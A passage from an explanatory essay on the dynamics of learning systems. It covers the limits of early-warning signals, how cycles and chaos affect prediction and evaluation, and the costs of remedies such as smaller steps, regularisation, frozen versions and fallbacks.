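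Early warnings of abrupt change can fail even with better data. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, point out that critical slowing down does not precede every abrupt change and can also occur when none follows. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the signs may appear in complex systems only very close to the threshold.

Studies of past collapses can also make the method look better than it is. In simulations for *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), systems that collapsed purely by chance showed the same patterns as systems approaching a threshold. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) adds that researchers can choose measurements and alarm levels that fit past transitions but fail on future ones.

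None of these studies tested machine learners. Engineers can usually log every update and repeat runs, which ecologists can't. But the theory requires conditions to change slowly, so engineers can't use it to anticipate a sudden change in the data.

### What each behaviour lets one predict

| Behaviour | What one can predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | the state itself, while conditions last | at $a = 0.9$, $x$ stays at 1 |
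| Cycle | the state, if one knows the phase | at $a = 1.1$, 0.815 is followed by 1.116 |
| Chaos | the near future, long-run averages and bounds | at $a = 1.5$, a run near 1 stays between 0.23 and 1.24 |
| Constant reorganisation | at best, that the near future will resemble the recent past | trading rules in the Santa Fe market stopped working later |

The phase of a two-step cycle is easy to track, but the phase of a cycle in continuous time is harder to predict. After a small disturbance, the system returns to the loop, but nothing corrects its timing, so the timing shifts add up until the phase is unknown.

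The bounds for $a = 1.5$ follow from Hofmann's formula for the largest overshoot. A predictable average isn't necessarily useful. At $a = 2$, the loss averages 0.125 and $x$ averages 0, but a network with its weight fixed at 0 would have a loss of 0.25, the highest in the run.

### Why an evaluation can mislead

At $a = 1.1$, the loss alternates between two values. An engineer who evaluates the network every 100 steps always sees the same value and may conclude that training has converged. Evaluating several consecutive steps would reveal the cycle. At $a = 2$, about one evaluation in seven shows a loss below a tenth of the average, so a single good result does little to predict the next one. The AI-Farol simulations showed that the spread between separate runs isn't enough to identify the behaviour either.

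A learner that has converged can still perform badly. Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained networks to play the prisoner's dilemma, and they mostly settled near mutual defection, where each player earns 1 point rather than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Convergence also depends on conditions staying the same. If the target output in the quartic example changes from 1 to $c$, the minima move to $\pm\sqrt c$ and the multiplier becomes $1 - 2ac$. At $a = 0.9$, raising the target by 20% changes the multiplier from −0.8 to −1.16. The settled network then starts to cycle, even though the step size has not changed.

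### Practical measures and their costs

**Smaller steps** slow learning. Near the minimum of the quartic loss, reducing an error 100-fold takes 21 steps at $a = 0.9$ and 228 at $a = 0.01$. Hofmann also shows that in wide linear networks, different parts have different thresholds, and the best step size can be above the lowest threshold. For learners with opposed interests who move simultaneously, smaller steps only slow the outward spiral.

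**Slower updates** help if they make each correction smaller. This happens when only some drivers reconsider their route each day, though small imbalances then take longer to correct. Retraining less often leaves each correction full-sized. It can do harm, as with the road forecasts, because the delays have time to respond fully before the next correction. The evidence for both effects comes from traffic models, not real roads.

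**Regularisation** can stop cycles between opposed learners, and theorems support this for simple games. But it usually causes a permanent error, as in the road forecasts.

Engineers can freeze a version of a learning system and deploy exactly what they tested. If the loss is fixed, as in the quartic example, they can keep a version with a low loss even when training never settles. In a game, an opponent can learn to exploit a frozen strategy, so a mixture of versions is safer. A frozen model also can't adapt when conditions change, and people may still change their behaviour in response to it.

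**Automatic corrections** may remove a symptom without solving the problem. Farid tried raising the temperature when a language model started to repeat itself, deleting the text back to the start of the loop, and adjusting the temperature continuously. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

**A fallback** is a simpler system that takes over when the adaptive one goes wrong. Engineers have to maintain it and test it in the conditions where it would be needed, and operators need to know when to switch. On the X-15, Adams could have switched off the adaptive autopilot, but he had no warning of the problem with its gain. NASA's reviewers thought switching it off would probably have prevented the final limit cycle. That is plausible, but nobody could test it on that flight.
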